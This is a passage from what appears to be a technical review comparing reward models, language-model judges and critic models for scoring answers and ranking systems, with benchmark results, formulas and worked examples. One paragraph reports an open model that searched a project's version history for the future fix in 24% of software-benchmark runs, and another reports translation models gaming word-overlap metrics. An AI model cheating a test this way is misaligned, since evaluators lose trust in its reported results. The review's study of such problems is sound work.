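Judging has also become more accurate for the same price. A judge's score varies from one call to the next, so averaging several scores removes some of the noise. Lail and Markham tested averaging on RewardBench 2. Their judges scored each of the four answers to a prompt with a whole number from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time, and 20.4% of prompts ended in a tie. With eight scores per answer, accuracy rose to 81.5% and ties fell to 4.5%. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one, because the model processed each answer once and generated all eight scores from it. Three scores per answer gave about 70% of the improvement.

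Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did better still, reaching 85.8% with eight scores per answer and one extra sentence of instructions, for 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score. The extra sentence varied with the type of prompt. For mathematics, it was an instruction to focus on whether the steps were valid and the final answer correct. Haiku reached 84.8% without the extra sentence, so the repeated scoring mattered much more than the sentence did.

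Saha and colleagues save money by giving more calls to the answers whose scores vary most. If answer i has score variance σᵢ² and the budget is B calls, the number of calls for that answer should be:

nᵢ = B × σᵢ² / (sum of all the variances)

For two answers with variances of 1 and 4 and a budget of ten calls, five calls each would give standard errors of 0.45 and 0.89. The formula assigns two calls to the first answer and eight to the second, which makes both standard errors 0.71. An equal split would need 16 calls to reduce the larger error to 0.71. The variances are unknown at the start, so the method first estimates them from a few calls per answer. In tests on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chat answers, it needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error.

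A reward model gives essentially the same score each time it evaluates the same response, so it does not need repeated calls. However, its mistakes also repeat, so averaging repeated scores does not remove them.

A judge can also give a score without an explanation. If GPT-5.4 did this in the example above, the bill would fall from $5 to about $2, but the scores would probably be somewhat less accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing in several sizes. Some answered with a single letter, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, though the two groups were also trained with different methods.

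### Which scorer finds the better answer

RewardBench 2 offers the most detailed comparison of reward models and language-model judges. Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, asking it to choose among the four answers or to rate them one at a time, and reported the higher score. Even with that advantage, no judge matched the 84.1 scored by the best reward model they tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The closest were two versions of LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI, which scored 82.1 and 80.5. Both have at least 70 billion parameters, while the reward model has eight billion. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5.

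The table adds Lail and Markham's best result, from Haiku 4.5. They left out the Ties domain and weighted every prompt equally, so the last row gives the other two scores recalculated in the same way.

| Domain | Skywork V2 reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | Haiku 4.5, judge with eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 86.1 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 68.1 |
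| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | – |
| All prompts except Ties | 89.2 | 80.4 | 85.8 |

The reward model has the highest overall score, but Haiku beats it in three of the five domains they share. The reward model's lead comes mainly from the Focus domain, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Both judges lose many points there, perhaps because each wrong response reads well on its own. Either judge would be a better choice than the reward model for a benchmark of mathematics answers.

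The result also depends on picking the right reward model. Apart from the two LMUnit judges, only two models in Malik and colleagues' table outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third premise therefore holds for the best reward models but not for most others.

The same Skywork series had a larger lead in later comparisons. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared an eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model with Qwen3-32B, an open language model used as a judge, on four benchmarks.

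| Benchmark | Skywork V2 reward model | Qwen3-32B, judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.6% | 86.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.6% | 73.2% |
| RM-Bench | 92.3% | 72.6% |
| JudgeBench | 76.4% | 61.5% |

RM-Bench tests whether a scorer can recognise better content when the worse answer has the more attractive style. Older reward models were poor at this. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, report that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 on the original RewardBench, against 86.7 for GPT-4o, but only 67.3 on RM-Bench, against 72.5 for GPT-4o. On RM-Bench's code questions, the Skywork model scored 53.2, barely better than guessing.

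Their comparison covers only that earlier generation of Skywork models. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the Llama-based V2 model at 92.8 on RM-Bench, against 73.1 for GPT-4o. In one generation, reward models went from a five-point deficit to a lead of almost 20 points. Part of that lead may come from the test format, because judges often compare RM-Bench answers in pairs while reward models score them separately. For this reason, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns against comparing the two kinds of score directly.

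The judges in these comparisons are also weak by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized open model. Haiku's results suggest that a newer judge, used well, closes much of the gap.

Specialisation doesn't fully explain why reward models do well. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that language models trained specifically to judge did not consistently beat general ones, even at 70 billion parameters. Most of the specialised judges also favoured an answer because of its position. A reward model avoids this bias because it scores each answer separately.

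### JudgeBench and questions with right answers

Most preference benchmarks mix correctness with style. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate correctness in *JudgeBench*. They took difficult questions with known answers and sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right some of the time, then paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, a scorer can't rely on stylistic differences between models. The benchmark has 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

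| Scorer | Type | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 76.8% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Judge | 44.6% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Judge | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

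Tan and colleagues point out that the eight-billion-parameter reward model far outperformed the language model it was built from, by 62.3% to 40.9%. Their scoring rule exaggerates that difference because it gives reward models a higher baseline. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders and got credit only if it chose the correct answer at least once and never chose the wrong one. A judge that guessed at random, without declaring ties, would score 25%, while a reward model that assigned random scores would get 50%, because the order of the answers can't affect it. The rule still makes sense for judges, since a verdict that changes with the order is worth little.

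GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the benchmark consists of questions that were hard for it. When the team built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

These problems don't affect the comparison with o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. O3-mini beat every reward model by at least 16 percentage points despite the stricter rule. Its accuracy rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 80.9% at high effort, so the tokens that Lambert hoped to save improved its verdicts. On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, the same as random guessing.

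Reward models have since caught up with that result. *Skill-RM* reports that the Llama-based Skywork V2 model scores 80.0% on JudgeBench, close to o3-mini at high effort, without generating any text. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained to reason scores 82.0% in the same table. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports a lower score for the reward model, 76.4%, but this is still well above Qwen3-32B's. The scoring rule doesn't explain that gap, because random guessing scored 50% in that test.

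Tan and colleagues also asked the judges to solve the questions themselves, and found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy as a solver. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. If that pattern holds, general models have one lasting advantage over reward models, because each more capable language model is also a better judge on release, whereas somebody has to train a new reward model to keep up.

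### Evaluation metrics and reward models

Long before chat models, researchers in translation and summarisation used both formulas and trained models to score generated text. These scorers are called evaluation metrics. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that metrics and reward models are essentially the same kind of tool. Both take generated text and return a score meant to match human judgment, and both can give a high score for a superficial feature rather than for quality.

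Evaluation metrics have also served as rewards. Around 2016, researchers trained translation and summarisation models using metrics that count words shared with a reference text. The models learned to produce awkward text that shared many words with the reference. Later metrics that compared meaning reduced this problem.

To test whether researchers in the two fields learn from each other, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and examined their citations. Gehrmann counted a cited paper as a metrics paper if its title or abstract contained "metric", and as a reward model paper if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers went to their own field, compared with 15% to 20% for metrics papers.

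Reward model papers also cited newer work. In 2025, the papers they cited were 3.6 years old on average, while those cited by metrics papers were 5.0 years old.

The exact percentages are uncertain, as Gehrmann acknowledges. The search would not count a paper that introduces a metric without using the word "metric", so it probably misses some links between the fields. It also found only 76 papers on language-model judges over three years. A low rate of cross-citation doesn't by itself show that either field has missed something useful.

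The first of two experiments on that question used translation pairs from a multilingual version of RewardBench, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, with the two models that had done best on the hard pairs.

| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
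|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

For translations out of English, CometKiwi averages 77%, ahead of Aya at 74% and GPT-4o at 70.5%. For translations into English, it is the weakest of the three. Its lead out of English is impressive for such a small, old model, but doesn't make it the best scorer overall.

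The second experiment tested how well models judge whether an article supports the claims in its summary. It used 7,793 examples from SEAHORSE, a multilingual set of human ratings. A model trained on SEAHORSE ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for six prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The trained model had an advantage because it could learn the habits of the people who rated the test examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while the human raters agreed only 73% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may reflect noise in the ratings.

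Gehrmann presents these experiments as evidence that reward models lag behind metrics on specialised tasks. However, every large model in them was a general language model acting as a judge, and the experiments included no reward model that returns a single number. They support part of Lambert's argument, because a small trained scorer matched or beat much larger judges on the kind of text it was trained for. They don't show that a general-purpose reward model would do the same.

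### Why one tool may not replace the other

Despite the similarities, Gehrmann advises against merging metrics and reward models. A metric usually measures one aspect of quality, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, under a definition that different organisations can share. A reward model has to cover everything its developer wants, including which requests to refuse. Two companies with different refusal policies need different reward models, and neither company's reward model would be a neutral judge of the other's chat model.

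Another reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers train models to score well on a reward model and then grade them with the same reward model, the grades may reflect its mistakes. Gehrmann also fears that relying on a few shared scorers would push every developer towards the same narrow idea of quality.

Judges and reward models also take different inputs. Many metrics compare a text with a reference, and Gehrmann notes that this still works better than scoring without one. A judge can take a reference answer along with the answer it is grading, but a standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer, so it can't use a reference.

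### How much of today's evaluation the argument covers

Lambert wrote when chat benchmarks were central to evaluating new models. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how evaluation has changed. Language-model judges became popular in 2022 and 2023, when models began to answer open-ended questions. Developers then turned to harder tests of mathematics, code and reasoning, where a program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code. The leading tests now give agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a real software project or completing a piece of professional work.

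A reward model adds little where a program can check the result. These newer tests still use judges for several tasks, but most of those tasks don't suit a reward model either. One is finding the final answer in a long response, which simple pattern matching often fails to do when a model uses an unexpected format. Another is grading long agent runs that no program can check. *OSReward* (2026), for example, tested 27 judges on tasks that agents carried out on a computer. Each judge read the instruction and a record of the agent's steps, then decided whether the agent had succeeded and briefly explained why.

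Judges can also check for cheating. Lambert cites an open model that searched a project's version history for the future fix in 24% of its runs on a software benchmark. A reward model that read only the task and the finished code would rate the solution as good. Detecting the cheating requires reading the record of the agent's actions.

Judge fees are also a smaller share of the total cost. Lambert reports that a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000. Most of that presumably pays for running the agents, which may work for hours on each task and repeat it several times, so free judging would save little.

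The argument still applies to open-ended answers that developers need to score in bulk. At the rates in the table above, grading 1,000 chat answers at each of 200 points during training would cost $1,000 with GPT-5.4 and $24 with the reward model. For data selection, choosing the best of 32 answers to each of 100,000 prompts means scoring 3.2 million answers, which would cost about $16,000 with GPT-5.4 and $384 with the reward model.

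## From scoring answers to ranking models

Most of the evidence for reward models comes from tests of whether they pick the best of a few answers to one prompt, but a benchmark has to rank language models. Lambert assumes that a reward model that picks the better answer will also rank the better language model higher. This is often true, but it depends on how the developer combines scores across prompts and on whether the reward model's mistakes favour particular language models.

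### Why scores on different prompts don't compare

Preference training sets no common zero across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss shows why. If a and b are again the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, adding a constant c to the score of every answer to that prompt gives:

loss = ln(1 + e^((b + c) − (a + c))) = ln(1 + e^(b − a))

The constant c cancels whatever its value, and it can be different for every prompt, so no amount of preference data can determine it.

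Statisticians face a milder version of this problem when they rank players or products. Their scores have only one arbitrary constant, because a chain of comparisons links all the items. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends setting that constant so that the scores sum to zero. Preference pairs, however, never link answers to different prompts, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues shifted all of a reward model's scores by the same amount, which leaves the differences between prompts in place.

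When two models answer the same prompts, each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The differences between prompts that inflated Landesberg's overall correlation also cancel, but both effects remain if the models answer different prompts. Suppose two equally good models answer separate sets of questions, and the constants average −1.5 for the first model's set and +2.0 for the second's. The second model's average reward will be 3.5 points higher, even though its answers are no better. For the same reason, a higher average on recipes than on code doesn't show that a model is better at recipes.

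### Average reward and win rate

Even when two models answer the same prompts, a developer can compare them by average reward or by how often each model's answer scores higher. In this invented example, the two methods rank the models differently.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a tax form | 1.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| Write a wedding toast | 2.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Summarise an article | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
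| Repair a database query | −1.1 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Translate a poem | −3.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.54 | −0.44 |

Model A wins on four prompts out of five, but model B has the higher average score because of the poem. A third method converts the score gap on each prompt into a Bradley-Terry probability and averages the probabilities. This gives model A an expected win rate of 49%.

The right choice depends on what the gap of −4.0 represents. If model A's translation was offensive, users may care about it more than about four slight improvements. If a length limit cut the translation off, the score may mean little, and the win rate is safer. *Better than Average* (2021) recommends fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the prompt-by-prompt results, since plain averages ignore which system won on each item. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022)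 compared both methods on six metrics and four language pairs and found that they often ranked systems differently.

Win rates also require an opponent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard save money by comparing every model with a single baseline, but *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) shows that the choice of baseline affects the ranking. It uses Kendall's τ to compare the ranking from each baseline with a human ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.19 higher with the best baseline than with the worst. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, perhaps because most models lost to it so often that their results looked alike.

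A reward model scores each answer on its own, so it doesn't need a baseline model for comparison. Scoring 63 models on 500 prompts takes 31,500 scores, which are enough to compute win rates for all 1,953 pairs of models. A judge that compared answers directly would need 976,500 comparisons to cover the same pairs. Judges that rate answers one at a time also need only 31,500 ratings, but they often give competing answers the same score.

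### Random errors and shared biases

A scorer that is often wrong can still rank models correctly if its errors don't favor either model. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 60% of prompts, and a scorer judges 70% of pairs correctly and makes its errors at random. Model A then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the comparisons, which is enough to rank it first if there are many prompts.

Another scorer judges 80% of pairs correctly, but all of its errors favour model B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. With this scorer, model A wins only 60% − 20% = 40% of comparisons. The table shows the chance that each scorer ranks model A first.

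| Prompts | 70% accurate, random errors | 80% accurate, errors favour B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 66% | 15% |
| 100 | 79% | 2% |
| 500 | 96% | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Below 0.01% |

Adding more prompts helps the less accurate scorer rank the models correctly, but makes the more accurate one almost certain to rank them incorrectly. Accuracy on single pairs can't distinguish these cases because it counts errors without recording which model each error favored.

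A scorer can also rank models wrongly even if it treats every model alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) analyses judges whose behaviour doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. This consistency is enough to recover the true ranking when answers are either right or wrong, but not when there are three or more levels of quality. Suppose bad, acceptable and good answers are truly worth 0, 1 and 2 points, but a judge gives them 0, 1.8 and 2 on average. A model with 60% good and 40% bad answers deserves 1.2 points and gets 1.2. The judge ranks it below a model whose answers are all acceptable, which deserves 1.0 but gets 1.8.

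### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval shows how large a shared bias can be. Its baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates the probability that each answer is better than the baseline's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to answer either concisely or in detail. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

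They corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term)

Here, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the judge's verdicts on that model's answers, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Setting d to zero estimates what the judge's preference would be if the answers were equally long.

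Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the predicted preference is 55%. Without the length term, it falls to 40%.

The correction narrowed the range for the baseline model from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain a difference of this size (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 that gives short answers rose 20 places, while several open models that give long answers fell eight.

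The correction was incomplete, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The correction also created a new way to inflate the win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

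A developer could fit a similar regression to the differences between a reward model's scores. But extra length sometimes adds useful content, and a regression can't easily separate that from padding. It also corrects only for features the developer measures.

### How well reward models rank systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large-scale test of reward models and judges as rankers of whole systems. Eight reward models and ten language-model judges scored answers from 63 language models to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard. Each judge was used in four formats: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal rating from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the answer was good, and a comparison with an older GPT-4's answer. Counting each judge and format pair separately, there were 48 scorers, which produced about 1.5 million scores.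 The reference ranking came from about 300,000 human votes on hard English prompts in Chatbot Arena.

The table shows selected scorers, each with its best format and its best way of combining scores.

| Scorer | Type | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Judge | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Judge | 0.81 |
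| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 0.79 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward model | 0.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Judge | 0.66 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Reward model | 0.64 |

A τ of 0.82 means that about 91% of model pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking. An eight-billion-parameter reward model ranked systems about as well as judges many times its size, which is good evidence for Lambert's proposal. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because their results come from the best of four formats.

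Reward models were also less sensitive to set-up. The τ for Mistral Large as a judge ranged from 0.36 to 0.81, depending on the format and how its scores were combined, while URM's stayed between 0.81 and 0.82. For seven of the eight reward models, average reward gave a better ranking than win rate, usually by less than 0.02. The largest difference was ArmoRM's, 0.80 against 0.76. The size of the gaps between rewards therefore seems to carry some useful information, despite the risk from outliers.

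A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench did not reliably predict how well it ranked language models. Likewise, in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model's ability to rank language models hardly predicted how useful it was for selection.

Gera and colleagues also measured bias, the difference between a model's win rates under a scorer and under human votes. Most scorers overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first. They underrated one version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the scorers. Scorers with larger biases tended to rank systems less well, with a correlation of −0.56. Decisiveness, the tendency to exaggerate people's preference for one model over another, was associated with better rankings. For example, when people preferred one model about 80% of the time, the Llama 405B judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the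 time. This exaggeration makes real differences between models easier to detect with few prompts.

The 63 models varied widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank, whereas developers more often compare two versions of the same model. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual tests of judges for this reason in *The Progress Illusion* and argue for testing them on systems closer in capability.

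### What happens when the judge changes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five recent judges on nine models, using 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with a human vote. They measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also resampled the verdicts to find how many each judge needed to identify the model people preferred. The last column shows how many of the 23 model pairs with a clear human preference were ones where 100 verdicts were not enough.

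| Judge | κ | Kendall's τ | Pairs not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |

The top two judges often disagreed with individual voters but put 34 of the 36 model pairs in the same order as people did. For 22 of the 23 clear pairs, they needed only 25 verdicts, while people sometimes needed more. Random errors should average out in this way. The other three judges had systematic preferences that more verdicts couldn't remove. For example, Opus and Sonnet ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

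These results measure agreement with voters, who may favor presentation over correctness, so the larger Claude models weren't necessarily worse judges. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Han and Kim included no reward models, but their remedy of comparing a scorer with a small set of human labels for the task before trusting it applies to any scorer.

### Weighting judges by reliability

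Combining judges is another possible remedy, but a majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges reached a τ of only 0.78, lower than either of the best two judges alone. A simple vote gives unreliable judges as much influence as reliable ones.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula. If models i and j have strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, the chance that judge k prefers model i is:

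P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

In one experiment, the judge kimi-k2-thinking-turbo had a γ of 3.51, and a distilled DeepSeek model had a γ of 0.046. For two models whose strengths differ by 0.5, the formula predicts that the Kimi judge will prefer the stronger one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51% of the time. The method estimates the models' strengths and the judges' sensitivities together, without human labels, by finding the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. A judge whose verdicts look random compared with the estimated ranking gets a low γ and has little influence on the result.

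On an early Chatbot Arena dataset with 20 models and ten judges, weighting raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though its lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, far smaller than the margin of error. In simulations where judges differed in sensitivity, the unweighted method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true strengths more often as data accumulated, because they shrank around the wrong values.

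The method assumes that judges make independent errors once the strengths and sensitivities are known. A shared bias breaks this assumption. If nine judges favour long answers and one doesn't, the estimated ranking will favour long-winded models, and the dissenting judge may get the lowest weight. Han and Kim found signs of such dependence: three low-cost judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of the excess may come from voters' mistakes, which would make several good judges disagree with the vote at once.

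### Weak agreement on marketing ideas

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) found that language-model judges clearly failed to reproduce a human ranking. In the study, 678 marketing and advertising professionals made 11,012 comparisons of ideas from 16 language models for 100 brands. Three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions. One set emphasised clear strategy, another surprise, and the third a balance of creativity and craft.

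Across three types of task, this gave 27 rank correlations with the professionals' rankings, ranging from 0.04 to 0.63 with a median of 0.33. With 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 is hard to distinguish from chance. Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. For example, emphasizing surprise lowered all three judges' agreement with the professionals on campaign ideas.

Part of the problem was that the models were nearly tied. The professionals' favourite would beat their least favourite only about 61% of the time. Win rates typically lay between 45% and 55%, and each model appeared in roughly 460 comparisons per task, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Even a perfect judge would have had a correlation well below 1. But noise doesn't explain why the judges often placed o3 near the top when the professionals placed it near the middle. Bhat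 and colleagues link this to o3's clear structure and close adherence to the brief, which suggests that the judges share a stylistic preference.

Judges can agree with human experts much more closely in other domains. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a κ of 0.907 between a judge and human experts, and rank correlations of at least 0.847 among three judges. Agreement in one domain is therefore weak evidence of agreement in another. The marketing study included no reward models, so it remains open whether one trained on the professionals' own comparisons would have ranked the models better.

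## What critic models add to a score

A ranking built from scores shows which model gave better answers, but not what was wrong with the worse ones. A critique describes an answer's faults in writing. It can show where a fault is, give a reason that a reader can check, and help a human grader notice a fault they would otherwise miss.

### A hidden error in a short program

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution uses startswith() to check that the path begins with the name of the safe directory. It works on ordinary inputs, so a grader could easily rate it highly.

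Suppose a reward model gives this solution 1.2 and a corrected version 1.9. The ranking is correct, but a reader can't tell from the score of 1.2 whether the problem is security, speed or a missing comment.

OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, generated a comment warning that users could get around the faulty startswith() check with symbolic links or similarly named directories. A reader can confirm the second problem in seconds, because "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" begins with "/safedir" but is outside that directory. The comment also identifies the code that needs to change. A grader who has never seen this mistake now only has to test a specific claim, which is much easier than finding the problem unaided.

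The comment recommends using os.path.commonpath instead, which compares whole directory names. That fixes the problem of similar names, but not the problem of symbolic links, which can sit inside the safe directory and point to a file elsewhere. The program would also have to resolve links before the check. The critic's advice is therefore incomplete, but a programmer who checks the advice can discover this.

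### Helping people find faults

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether critiques help graders. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to summarise one aspect of a passage and to critique such summaries. Labelers then wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model to use, edit or ignore.

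Labelers found about 50% more faults with the model's help. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

To check whether labelers were simply accepting false criticisms, the researchers had some labelers write misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Other labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

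Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can describe every flaw it detects. They trained the same model to answer whether an output, such as a summary, had any flaws, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. They then chose between two outputs either by this score or by how serious a flaw the model's critique had identified, as judged by people. The score led to better choices for summaries and logic puzzles, while critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension.

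For summaries, larger models did not narrow the gap. A score can therefore contain information that the critique leaves out, which is a reason to keep both. Some of that information may not help a grader much. For example, the researchers suggest that the score may reflect a writing style associated with poor summaries.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT applied the idea to code. McAleese and colleagues trained it in four steps:

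1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
3. They rated three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, then used PPO to train a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

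The planted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for. When they rated critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less often, and critics trained only on those ratings performed much worse.

The reward model also selects among finished critiques, in a variant of best-of-n. The critic writes four candidates, then extends the best two in each of three further rounds, with four continuations each. This gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest value of:

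reward model score + c × number of comments

Raising c favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims.

### What CriticGPT found and what it invented

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained a natural bug, and in more than 80% when it contained a planted one. CriticGPT also caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers wrote fewer comments. They roughly estimate that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT's bug detection.

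CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote far more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering out bad ones.

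The researchers also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated flawless. Most of the tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second labelers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

This comparison probably exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Reading a criticism may also have made reviewers harsher. About three quarters of the critic's reports did not identify a serious problem.

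False alarms matter even more in automated code review, where most changes may be sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug. A critic finds 80 of those bugs but also reports a serious bug in 20% of the other 900 programs. Only 80 of its 260 reports, or 31%, are right. On a test containing only buggy programs, the same critic would score 80%.

Every program in CriticGPT's two main test sets contained a known bug, so the tests don't measure how often it raises false alarms on correct code. The programs were also short, and none spanned several files. A team considering a critic for code review should test it on the team's past code changes, including many that turned out to be fine.

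### Writing a critique before giving a score

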